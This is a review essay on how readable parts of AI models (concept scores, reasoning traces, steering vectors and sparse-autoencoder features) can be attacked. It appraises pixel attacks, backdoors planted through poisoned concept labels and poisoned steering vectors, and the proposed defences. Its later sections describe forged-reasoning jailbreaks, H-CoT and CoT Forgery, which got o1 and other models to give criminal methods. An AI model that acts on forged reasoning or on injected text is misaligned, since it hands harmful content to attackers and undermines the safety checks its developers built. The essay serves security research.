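# Readable concepts, reasoning traces and steerable features as a route for attacking AI models

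## What can be read, what can be edited, and who the attacker is

An AI model turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate steps. In most models, these steps are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. But researchers and companies have built systems in which people can understand some of the steps. Some image classifiers score named concepts before they decide, some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and some tools attach plain-English labels to patterns inside a model. An intermediate step that a person can understand is a readable intermediate representation.

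People want such steps so that they can check and sometimes fix them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who notices that a model has mistaken an artefact on an x-ray for a bone spur. She corrects that one judgement, and the model recomputes how severe the arthritis is. Anyone else with the same access can change the judgement maliciously. Whether that makes the model easier to attack depends on what the step is, who can change it, and how the rest of the model uses it.

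### Three kinds of readable step

Take a program that names the species of a bird from a photograph. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species with nothing legible in between. A concept bottleneck model first scores attributes such as "curved beak" or "long tail" and then computes the species from those scores alone. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, writes the design as

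$$y = g(f(x))$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $f$ turns it into a list of concept scores, and $g$ turns the scores into a species $y$. (Koh and colleagues write $f(g(x))$ for the same thing, with the letters swapped, which can confuse anyone who reads both.) In the simplest version $g$ is a weighted sum. Each species has a weight for each concept, and the species with the highest total wins. If "curved beak" has a large positive weight for hawks, raising that score pushes the answer towards hawk. The bird model that Koh and colleagues built has 112 attributes and 200 species to choose from.

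An edit must still be numerical, even when the person making it thinks in words. In some versions of that bird model, a person marks the beak as curved by replacing the raw score with a value near the top of its range in training.

The second kind of step is text. If you ask a reasoning model whether you can catch the 10:15 when the bus takes forty minutes, it will write out the sum before it replies. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, so the trace is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. People dispute whether the trace fully and accurately describes what went into the answer, but an attacker only needs the answer to change when the trace does.

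A model's reasoning trace is part of the same continuous stream of tokens as everything else the model reads. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the provider's software divides this stream with separate role tags for the system's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its replies, and tool text, which is material from outside, such as web pages. The tags also indicate how the model should treat each kind of text. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat tool text as information, never as commands, but is meant to act on its own reasoning. Thought injection, meaning text made to pass for that reasoning, relies on providers controlling the tags but not the style of the words between them.

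The third kind sits deeper. As a language model works through a text, its layers compute lists of numbers, the activations, that represent the text so far. The residual stream is the running list that passes from one layer to the next, with each layer adding its contribution. One can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to things a person would recognise, such as a topic, a mood or a language. Activation steering pushes the point along one of those directions while the model runs:

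$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at some layer, no longer the model's input. The steering vector $v$ gives the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. The model's weights don't change. The remaining layers process the modified state to produce the next token (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

Where does $v$ come from? Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. A sturdier recipe averages over many pairs of texts, one text in each pair showing some trait and the other lacking it:

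$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(x_i^-)$$

with $h$ standing for the activations at the chosen layer. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, use this raw difference, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, rescale every vector to length one. Equal values of $\alpha$ in two papers therefore need not mean equal pushes.

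Subtraction only finds a direction that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands with no such prompting. It is a small network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and either a penalty during training or a rule that keeps only the largest few entries removes most of the rest. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$ from $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature with its own column in $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the residual stream. Adding that column to the stream as $v$ turns the feature up.

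Features are only numbered when training ends, and they are labelled later. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used one language model to explain a feature from texts that activate it, and another to predict from that explanation whether the feature would be active on new texts. A label such as "Portuguese" is thus a hypothesis, scored by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, apply a stricter test. They delete the feature's direction from the residual stream and check whether the model gets worse at Portuguese in particular or at every language.

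The decoder's copy, $\hat{x}$, is never exact, even when every feature is labelled perfectly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that anyone who works only through features cannot see the remainder, $x - \hat{x}$. An attacker who can add any vector to $x$ is not restricted to the features.

Whether an outsider can do any of this depends mostly on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Some developers publish them, as Meta does for Llama and Google does for Gemma. With open weights, anyone can run the model on their own machine and read or overwrite every activation in it. Wong and colleagues worked on three such models, for which SAEs covering every layer were already public. A closed model runs on its owner's servers, and outsiders get only what the interface provides, usually text.

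### Reading, writing and trusting

Calling all of these systems "transparent" combines at least three separate properties. The first is whether people can read a step. The second is whether an outsider has write access to it, meaning the ability to change it. The third is how much the later computation depends on the step, which can be measured by changing only that step and seeing how far the output moves.

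Koh and colleagues describe networks whose concept scores are all readable, but editing those scores doesn't always change the output. When a network predicts concepts and species in parallel from the same photograph, editing a concept score has no effect on the predicted species, because the network never uses the scores to choose it. When the species predictor receives both the scores and the photograph, an edit has some effect, but the network can still detect "curved beak" in the pixels, which can offset the correction. An edit has its full effect only when the species predictor receives nothing but the scores.

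A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations of an ordinary network to detect a concept. It can make the concept readable without providing a good way to edit it. Koh and colleagues note that it is unclear how to modify the activations to change only that concept.

Reasoning traces on a closed service are a more familiar example, since seeing a trace doesn't let an evaluator alter it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists traces among the things an evaluator may sometimes see without access to the model's internals.

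The opposite combination, write access and trust without readability, is far more common and gets less attention. Almost every hidden layer of an open-weight model is unreadable, but anyone with a copy of the model can overwrite it, and the layers after it use whatever they receive.

Making a model's output depend on its concept scores or reasoning trace exposes it to tampering, but the legitimate uses need that dependence. The radiologist's correction works only if the final prediction follows the concept scores. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists among the weak points of AI agents that the reasoning layer treats its own chain of reasoning as ground truth. That is a fair criticism, but a trace that didn't affect the answer would be useless for reasoning. Because correction and tampering are the same operation done by different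 people, tamper resistance (how well a system keeps its intended behaviour when someone edits its inputs, reasoning, activations or weights) has to come largely from controlling who can make edits or checking the edits they make.

Write access can also be indirect. Someone who submits a photograph to the bird classifier can't edit the "curved beak" score directly, so they have to find a change to the pixels that makes $f$ compute a different one.

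### What the attacker can reach

Security researchers usually classify attackers by whether they have black-box, grey-box or white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers everything, including weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune (train the model further on new data). These categories are useful, but they don't clearly separate reading a model from editing it, and authors define them differently. For example, *Expanding External Access* counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access.

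NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box only for what an attacker knows, and lists separately what an attacker can control. A person may know every weight of an open model and still only be able to send messages to a company's chatbot built on it. The ranking below is therefore based on what the attacker can change, starting with the weakest position.

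| Access | What the attacker can change | Route to a readable step |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | A photograph or other input that the attacker submits | Indirect: the model must compute a different step from the altered input |
| Text the model will read | A message, web page, email or file that enters the token stream | Indirect, but in the same medium as the reasoning trace |
| A steering interface | The strength of features or vectors on offer | Direct, within the limits the provider sets |
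| A shared file the victim installs | A steering vector, the texts behind it, or a plug-in | Direct, inside somebody else's model |
| Full weights | Everything in the attacker's own copy | Direct, and the attacker can bypass the readable step |

Text has its own row because a paragraph on a web page can look very much like a paragraph of reasoning in the trace. A photograph, by contrast, is an array of pixels and cannot look like a concept score, which is a number between zero and one.

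The shared file is the least obvious row. Aidakhmetov and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a bundle containing pairs of texts, the steering vector computed from them and a recommended strength. The user recomputes the vector to confirm that it matches, reads the texts, tries the vector on harmless requests and, if all seems well, installs it. So the victim makes the attacker's edit to the model. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, add the platform that hosts such files as a third party with its own defences, and warn that steering plug-ins can read and write the residual stream at any layer, which is more access than most steering interfaces would give. But the attacker has to prepare everything in advance, without knowing what the victim will ask.

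The ranking doesn't show differences in who gets hurt. Someone who steers a model through an interface, or edits weights on their own machine, is usually the model's user and knowingly tries to make it do something its developer trained it to refuse. The victim of a poisoned file or a hostile web page wanted the model to behave properly and believes that it is doing so.

### The matched control

Sridhar argues that interpretability itself gives concept bottleneck models a new attack surface. The concept scores do give an attacker a target that an ordinary classifier lacks, but they are a weakness because the attacker can overwrite them and $g$ relies on them, whether or not the concepts have names. If "curved beak" were renamed unit 17, $g$ would do the same arithmetic with the same weights, and overwriting the unit would change the answer just as much. An attacker who has the weights would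 not need to know what unit 17 stood for, because the weights show which species it favours.

Sridhar's second consideration is that the concept layer is narrow, with a few hundred numbers at most, while an image has many thousands. Narrowness might well matter, but it doesn't depend on the concepts having names. Koh and colleagues trained a network with an unnamed layer of the same width to compare accuracy. Attacking a similar network would help separate the effects of the names and the width.

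A success on a readable layer, then, leaves the cause open. What narrows it down is a matched control: an attack made with the same access but without using the readable meaning. If the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{gain from readability} = \text{ASR}_{\text{readable}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

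and the same subtraction applies to bird classifiers, reasoning traces and labelled features. Korznikov and colleagues provide a model of how to do it for features. They steer with SAE features, one of them labelled "Portuguese", and they also steer with random directions of the same length at the same layer and strength. If the random directions do as well, the danger lies in letting people steer at all. For forged reasoning, the control could be the same argument in the same place, reworded so that it no longer sounds like a model thinking. For the bird classifier it could be an equally small change to the pixels, aimed straight at the species with no regard to the concepts.

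Many sensible baselines are not matched controls in this sense. Aidakhmetov and colleagues compare their poisoned steering vector with a clean one at the same strength. This is the right comparison for measuring the poison's effect, but both vectors carry the same readable label, so it cannot show what the label contributes.

The comparison also has to match the number of attempts. If an attacker tries a thousand labelled features and keeps the best one, the fair baseline is the best of a thousand random directions. Comparing the best feature with the average random direction would make the labels look useful even if they had been assigned at random.

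Readability may still help attackers. A visible trace shows them what style to copy, and a public list of labelled features helps them find features to edit. Some of that help may reduce the work an attack takes without raising its success rate. If a person with no programming skill could find a harmful setting in ten minutes by browsing labels, while an engineer without labels needed a long search to find one just as harmful, the subtraction above would give zero. The comparison should therefore also include the number of attempts and the skill they took.

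## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts

A person can correct a concept bottleneck model at test time because its concept predictor $f$ learns from attributes that people have labeled. Each training photograph has a species label and a list of attributes marked as present or absent. The predictor learns to match this list, so its "curved beak" score roughly tracks curved beaks. A birdwatcher who corrects a wrong score only has to rerun the species predictor $g$, without retraining anything. In the simplest version, this takes about twenty thousand multiplications, one for each pairing of an attribute with a species. The idea has since spread to text in Steerling-8B, a language model built on named concepts.

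Developers can train $f$ and $g$ sequentially or jointly, and the choice affects security. In sequential training, $f$ learns the attributes first and then stays fixed while $g$ learns. In joint training, both learn at once, and the concept scores can drift from the attributes towards whatever helps to identify the species.

### Falsifying the concepts without changing the answer

Someone who can only submit a photograph has to work through $f$. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, tested what such a person could do with small changes to the pixels, given a copy of the model to plan with. Unusually, their attacker doesn't want a wrong species. The aim is to make the model report false concepts while it goes on naming the same bird:

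$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(f(x+\delta)) = g(f(x))$$

No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, and $D$ measures how far the concept list has moved in the direction the attacker wants. At each small step of the search, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would move the chosen concepts in that direction, then shifts all the pixels accordingly. The search stops if the predicted species changes or the pixel changes reach $\epsilon$.

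An erasure attack pushes the score of a concept the model has marked as present below the cut-off. An introduction attack raises the scores of absent concepts above it, and a confounding attack does both to the same image. These attacks can succeed because $g$ maps many different concept lists to the same species. If an attribute has the same weight for hawks and cranes, its score can change by any amount without affecting the choice between them.

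Sinha and colleagues attacked models for handwritten digits (12 concepts), the 200 bird species (112 attributes) and knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 10 medical measurements such as bone spacing. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and left out those where the model already got the answer or many of the concepts wrong. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. In "hybrid" training, their own mixture of methods, only $f$ learns for the first half of training, and both parts of the model learn after that.

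| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Hybrid with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Joint training does worst throughout. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to concept scores that have picked up accidental correlations with the species. The measure is generous for birds and digits, since a drop in score from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a full erasure. The x-ray measurements are graded rather than yes-or-no, so the researchers counted an x-ray concept as erased only if its value moved by more than 2.

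Adding false concepts was harder for birds than for digits. On the jointly trained model, the introduction attack kept 92% of a bird's true concepts and added new ones equal to 33% of the original number, so a bird with 30 attributes would gain about 10 false ones. For digits, the added concepts equaled 114% of the original number, so they outnumbered the original ones.

Changing the concept scores can do harm even if the classifier's final answer stays right. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an x-ray on which the attacker has raised the score for bone spurs without changing the overall severity grade. A doctor who trusts the score might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a growth that isn't there. A doctor who looks at the x-ray herself would probably notice the error, but the concept list is less useful to her if she has to check every entry.

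Sinha and colleagues also ran a standard attack with the concept term switched off, and it erased only 1% of the bird concepts, compared with 66% when the term was on. The gap shows only that erasing concepts takes an attack aimed at them, since the standard attack wasn't trying to erase any. It isn't a matched control, because both attacks ran on the same concept model. The concept names didn't help the attacker, who would have targeted an unnamed "unit 17" the same way. Readability matters to this attack because somebody reads the concept list and acts on it, and an ordinary classifier produces no such list to falsify.

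Their defence is adversarial training. An inner loop alters each training photograph, within the pixel budget, to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible. An outer loop then trains the model to predict the concepts correctly on both the original and the altered copy. The table shows the resulting drop in erasures. The defended model also held up better when they doubled the pixel budget, with erasures on birds reaching 31%, compared with 99% for the jointly trained model.

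The defended bird model assigned the wrong species to 28% of birds, compared with 19% under ordinary joint training. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors as similar, which is hard to accept given the nine-point difference. The defense's benefit against introduction attacks is also uncertain, because they report a rate of 23% for the defended model in one table and 7% in another, apparently for the same budget.

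### The smallest edit that changes the species

Sridhar instead considers an attacker who can change the concept scores directly and wants the model to predict a wrong species. When $g$ is a weighted sum, an exact formula gives the smallest edit that achieves this.

Write $c$ for the list of concept scores. Species $k$ has weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, its bias, and its total is $w_k \cdot c + b_k$. Suppose the model names species $y$ and the attacker wants $t$. The lead of $y$ over $t$ is the margin

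$$m = (w_y - w_t)\cdot c + (b_y - b_t)$$

An edit $\delta$ to the concept scores closes the gap by $d \cdot \delta$, where $d = w_t - w_y$, so $t$ draws level once $d \cdot \delta = m$. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, $d \cdot \delta \le \|d\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it reaches that limit only when $\delta$ points the same way as $d$. The shortest edit is therefore

$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|d\|^2}\, d, \qquad \|\delta^*\| = \frac{m}{\|d\|}$$

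Take a model with three concepts and no biases. Hawks have weights $(2, 0, 1)$, cranes have weights $(0, 1, 1)$, and a photograph produces the scores $(0.8, 0.3, 0.5)$. Hawk totals 2.1 and crane 0.8, so the margin is 1.3. The difference in weights is $d = (-2, 1, 0)$, whose squared length is 5, and the smallest edit is

$$\delta^* = \frac{1.3}{5}(-2, 1, 0) = (-0.52,\ 0.26,\ 0)$$

with a length of about 0.58. The edit lowers the concept that favours hawks, raises the one that favours cranes by half as much, and leaves alone the third, which counts equally for both. The new scores are $(0.28, 0.56, 0.5)$, both species total 1.06, and the slightest further push produces a crane. (Sridhar adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the margin to get past the tie.)

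With more than two species, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can calculate this length for each rival and take the shortest. By default, Sridhar's algorithm instead replaces the requirement that the crane beat every rival with a set of equations in which all the losing species trail by exactly the same amount. Suppose we add a heron to the example, with weights of zero. Its total is always 0 and it is not a serious rival to the other species, but the equations now require hawk, crane and heron to tie, and the edit grows from 0.58 to 0.98. The edit also pushes the third concept score below zero, a value $f$ can never produce. Sridhar calls this algorithm optimal, but the edit it returns can be much longer than necessary.

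### What SPECTRA's 4,200 can mean

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{stability}} = -\log\big(1 + \|\delta^*\|^2\big)$$

The loss falls as the smallest edit gets longer, and a setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight this gets relative to accuracy. Sridhar trained models on 15 bird species, using all 312 attributes in the dataset. He summarises the result by saying that the smallest edit rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but those two figures come from different models.

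| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | Reported length of the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

The model that loses two points of accuracy has a length of 14.30. The one above 4,200 loses more than ten points.

The bigger problem is that even 14.30 is too long a distance to the boundary for a typical correctly named bird. Each of the 312 concept scores lies between 0 and 1, so every possible list of scores sits inside a cube whose opposite corners are $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If the model correctly names two birds of different species, they lie on opposite sides of the flat boundary between those species. The straight line joining them crosses that boundary, so their distances to it can't add up to more than the line's length, which is at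 most 17.7. The two distances therefore average at most about 8.8.

An edit of length 4,249 would have to move at least one concept score by 240, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a correctly classified bird were more than 17.7 from every boundary around its species, every possible concept list would fall within those boundaries, and the model would name that species for every photograph. With 15 roughly equally common species, it would be right about 7% of the time, but Sridhar reports 61.6% accuracy.

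So the 4,249 can't be the distance an attacker has to cover between two possible concept lists. Sridhar labels the column "relative" perturbation norm but doesn't say what it is relative to. The formula can still produce numbers this large. The concept scores contribute at most 17.7 to the length $m / \|d\|$, by the same limit on dot products. A much greater length has to come from dividing the difference in biases, or the constant $\epsilon$, by a weight difference $\|d\|$ that training has shrunk almost to zero.

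If the biases are responsible, the model hardly uses the concepts to choose between the two species. An attacker can't change that choice by editing concepts, but a birdwatcher who has spotted a mistake can't correct it that way either, and the bottleneck is meant to allow such corrections.

If $\epsilon$ inflated the figure, the model may not have become any safer. If every weight in the hawk example is divided by 1,000, the predictions stay the same and the true smallest edit is still 0.58, but the formula gives about 5 with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01. The tie-everything equations could also inflate the figure. We would need the trained weights to tell which happened.

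Sridhar also says the long edits make manipulation "computationally infeasible", but computing an edit takes one pass through a formula, however long the edit is.

None of this yet concerns photographs, and Sridhar needs a bridge from concept edits to pixels. The first half of it is sound. If $f$ never moves the concept scores by more than $L$ times the change in the pixels, then a concept edit of length $\|\delta_c\|$ needs a pixel change of at least $\|\delta_c\|/L$. Sridhar's Theorem 1 then says that, of two concept edits, the longer one always needs the larger pixel change, by at least

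$$\|\delta_x^{(2)}\| - \|\delta_x^{(1)}\| \ge \frac{1}{L}\big(\|\delta_c^{(2)}\| - \|\delta_c^{(1)}\|\big)$$

Sridhar gives no proof, and the claim doesn't follow. A house that costs at least £200,000 can still cost less than one that costs at least £100,000. A two-pixel picture gives a counterexample. Let the first concept equal the first pixel and the second concept equal a tenth of the second pixel, so that $L = 1$. Raising the second concept by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 1, while raising the first concept by 0.2 takes a pixel change of 0.2. The second edit is twice as long as the first, but its pixel change is a fifth of the size. The theorem requires that pixel change to be at least 0.1 larger.

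That matters because an attacker altering a photograph will target whichever concepts are easiest to change, and SPECTRA's loss doesn't account for how easily changes to pixels affect each concept. Sridhar's only evidence on actual photographs is two pictures of albatrosses. In both cases, altering the picture changes the undefended model's answer but not SPECTRA's. Two pictures are too few to establish a success rate, so it is still unknown whether SPECTRA protects against pixel attacks.

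### Backdoors in the concept labels

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that the model learns from that data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, put the trigger in the concept labels and left the training photographs unchanged.

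The basic method, CAT, has the attacker choose a target species and fit a simple classifier that distinguishes it from other birds by their attributes. The attacker then picks the attributes that matter least to this classifier, on the assumption that changes to them will go unnoticed. Most attributes in the bird data are absent from most birds, so the trigger marks all the chosen ones as present. The attacker writes this pattern into a small share of the training records and changes their species label to the target. The attack then depends on someone training a model on the altered data.

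A second version, CAT+, chooses the trigger greedily. It scores each pair of attribute and value by how strongly it is associated with the target species, adds the strongest pair to the trigger, and repeats until the trigger is full.

On birds, with a trigger of 20 attributes out of 116, the results for the main target species were these:

| Share of records poisoned | Accuracy without trigger (CAT / CAT+) | Attack success (CAT / CAT+) |
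|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | – |
| 2% | 80.4% / 80.3% | 24% / 78% |
| 5% | 78.2% / 78.8% | 36% / 88% |
| 10% | 75.0% / 75.5% | 59% / 93% |

The 93% is close to the best case. Lai and colleagues repeated the 10% experiment with 50 different target species, and CAT+ succeeded between 0.03% and 95% of the time, averaging 34%, while CAT averaged 31%. An attacker who would accept any wrong species can pick a favourable target, but one who needs a particular species mostly can't count on getting it.

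The experiment shows that the model learned the hidden rule, but not that an outsider can trigger it. To test the backdoor, Lai and colleagues ran each photograph through $f$ and then wrote the trigger directly into the concept scores, which they acknowledge a real attacker couldn't do. An attacker who could write to the scores wouldn't need a backdoor, because Sridhar's formula gives an edit that works on a clean model.

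To activate the trigger with a photograph, an attacker needs an image for which $f$ produces all 20 trigger values. Lai and colleagues first tried using a second network to redraw the photograph. The redrawn pictures activated the trigger 72% of the time, and CAT's success rate fell only from 59% to 53%. They say the pictures still don't look enough like the originals. The results are fairly convincing evidence that the attack is possible through images alone, though a person might well notice something wrong with the picture.

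Lai and colleagues tested whether people could spot the tampering by reading the concept labels. They gave three computer-vision experts 30 poisoned and 30 clean sets of concepts to sort. The experts were right 52%, 48% and 48% of the time, close to chance. The expert with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, got it by calling nearly everything poisoned. GPT-4 with vision did no better. One expert explained that much of the data was mislabelled to begin with, so a few more wrong attributes didn't stand out.

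The species labels would be a better place to look for tampering. At the highest dose, one in ten training records pairs a photograph of one bird with the name of another, and someone checking names against pictures should find that quickly. At 2% the search would take longer, and CAT+ already works at that dose for the main target species.

In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups the concepts by how similar their names are, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier gets only part of the trigger, which may keep most of them from learning to respond to it.

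With four groups and 5% of the bird records poisoned, CAT's success rate fell from 45% to 12% and CAT+'s from 90% to 17%. Accuracy on clean photographs did not fall. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, using six groups reduced CAT's success rate from 48% to 14% and CAT+'s from 64% to 9%.

These reductions are large, but they vary with the number of groups in no obvious pattern. On the animal data, four groups left CAT at 49% and five groups left CAT+ at 68%, both slightly worse than no defence. Ten groups worked well in every case that Lai and colleagues tried, but required about ten times as much training. The main comparison is with a single undivided classifier, so it doesn't show whether grouping by wording matters. Dividing the concepts at random might work just as well, in which case the reductions would not be due to readability.

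ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is much weaker than the measured results. Suppose $N_y$ of the classifiers vote for the winning species and $N_l$ for the runner-up. A trigger attribute sits in one group and can corrupt only that group's vote. A corrupted vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the result is safe as long as the number of trigger attributes is no more than

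$$\frac{N_y - N_l}{2}$$

(less a little for ties). With four groups this is at most 2, even when the vote is unanimous. The triggers in the bird experiment had 20 attributes, so the guarantee does not cover them, and the experiment is the only evidence of protection against them.

### Prototypes and borrowed concepts

Some evidence, however, suggests that named concepts are harder to tamper with than other readable designs. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) studied prototype networks in *Birds look like cars*. These networks compare patches of a new photograph with stored patches from training pictures, and the matching patches, such as two similar wings, serve as the explanation.

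Baniecki and Biecek took a network of this kind, ProtoViT, and replaced its stored bird patches with patches from photographs of cars. After they retuned the last layer, the best version named 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. Its explanations now matched a bird's eye to a headlight. In a second experiment, they planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network for medical images, and trained it to keep the trigger out of the explanation. The trigger changed the diagnosis for about 85% of the pictures that contained it.

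They argue that a concept bottleneck would resist the car trick, because it has no stored patches to swap and has to match human labels for every concept during training. They also expect backdoors to be easier to find in a concept model, since a person can compare the word "curved" with the beak in the picture. Their experiments are on ProtoViT and PIP-Net, so they have not tested either claim on concept bottlenecks.

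The first part seems right. The second is hard to reconcile with the CAT experiment, in which experts who could see the concept labels did no better than chance. It might hold for a dataset with few concepts and careful labels, such as knee x-rays labeled with ten measurements. Neither part applies to Sinha and colleagues' pixel attacks, because Baniecki and Biecek consider an attacker who edits or retrains the model and changes the user's photograph only by adding the trigger.

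People also use named concepts to explain ordinary classifiers, which don't have those concepts built in, and these tools have their own weak point. To test whether stripes affect a classifier's zebra score, a method called TCAV starts with a few dozen pictures of striped things. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates these pictures from random ones, then measures how much the zebra score rises along that direction.

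In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) made small changes to the striped pictures to move their activations towards those of unrelated images. The importance of stripes for zebras fell from between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the layer, to between 0.17 and 0.44. Random noise on the same pictures left it between 0.61 and 0.67, so ordinary damage to the images doesn't account for most of the drop. Brown and Kvinge also did the reverse, making corgis look important for recognising honeycombs.

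This attack doesn't change the classifier's answers, since TCAV only reads the activations, but it misleads whoever is auditing the model. The altered pictures could also mislead other audits, because researchers tend to reuse example pictures, and the changes that Brown and Kvinge computed on one network misled TCAV on two others with different designs.

### The same pixels against an ordinary classifier

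Sinha and colleagues and Sridhar both compared concept models with other concept models. Neither tested whether named concepts make a classifier easier to fool, which would mean giving an attacker the same pixel budget against a concept model and an ordinary one and counting how often the predicted species changes.

An attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects the species totals through $f$ and $g$ together, without looking at the concepts. A second attacker could use Sridhar's formula to choose a concept edit, then search for pixels that produce it. Any picture the second attacker finds is also available to the first. So we know without an experiment that, on the same model and budget, the best attack that ignores the concepts is at least as good as the best attack that goes through them. Real searches often miss the best attack, and a concept target might help a poor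 search find a better one, but it wouldn't expose a weakness that the direct attacker couldn't exploit.

The architecture itself could make the model easier or harder to attack. The narrow concept layer might make the predicted species easier to change, but having to match attribute labels might force the network to rely on beaks and wings instead of fragile background texture. A fair test would compare an ordinary classifier and a concept model built on the same base network, plus a network like Koh and colleagues' with an unnamed layer of the same width. The attacker would get the same pixel budget and number of steps against all three, and the test would count only photographs that all three classify correctly before the attack.

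## Forged reasoning in messages and web pages

Anyone who can send a chatbot a message can include text that imitates the chatbot's reasoning. Anyone who publishes a web page can do the same to an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) that might read it. These attackers can't write in the block that holds the model's own reasoning, because the provider's software controls the tags around it, but the attack succeeds if the model acts on the imitation anyway.

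### Copying a displayed trace

Some early reasoning models showed users their reasoning, so attackers could copy it. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 requests for criminal methods, each presented as teaching material for a class, for example of police trainees. OpenAI's o1 refused about 99% of the time. Its displayed reasoning began with a "justification" phase, in which it checked the request against its safety policy. If the request passed, o1 worked out the answer in an "execution" phase.

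Kuo and colleagues first added a forged passage in o1's style that justified the request as acceptable, but o1 still refused. They then forged only the execution phase. They asked o1 a milder version of each question, collected the reasoning it displayed, adapted that reasoning to the harmful request and sent both together. The table shows the share of attempts that produced the harmful answer. SelfCipher is an older attack that disguises the request.

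| Model | Request alone | SelfCipher | Forged working |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 32.0% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 34.0% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 75.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | – | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | – | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini answered most of the requests without any forgery, so only the OpenAI models tell us much about what it adds.

It's less clear why the forged reasoning worked. Kuo and colleagues suggest that it gets the model to skip the safety check and carry on solving the problem, but it may also have helped by supplying part of an answer. On Gemini, forged reasoning taken from a reply with four criminal schemes led to new replies with at least four. A matched control would have given o1 the same reasoning in a style unlike its own. SelfCipher can't replace that control because it changes nearly everything about the message.

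Their main advice to developers is to stop displaying safety reasoning, since it shows attackers how the model interprets its policy and what its thinking looks like. They approved of OpenAI's decision to blank out the reasoning for some dangerous requests on the o3-mini website. Their own o3-mini result suggests that this won't achieve much alone. The version they attacked displayed no reasoning, so they reused the working they had collected from o1, and it succeeded 98% of the time. (They describe o3-mini's results as lower than o1's and blame the borrowed reasoning, but the figures in their table are higher.)

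### One forged paragraph

Ye and colleagues developed a similar attack, CoT Forgery, in late 2025 for a contest in which OpenAI invited people to find flaws in its models. The attack imitates the distinctive style in which OpenAI's reasoning models reasoned at the time, with clipped syntax, recurring words and frequent discussion of safety. A second language model writes a paragraph in that style which cites an invented policy and concludes that the attacker's request is allowed. The attacker puts the paragraph and the request in a single message and sends it once, without access to the weights.

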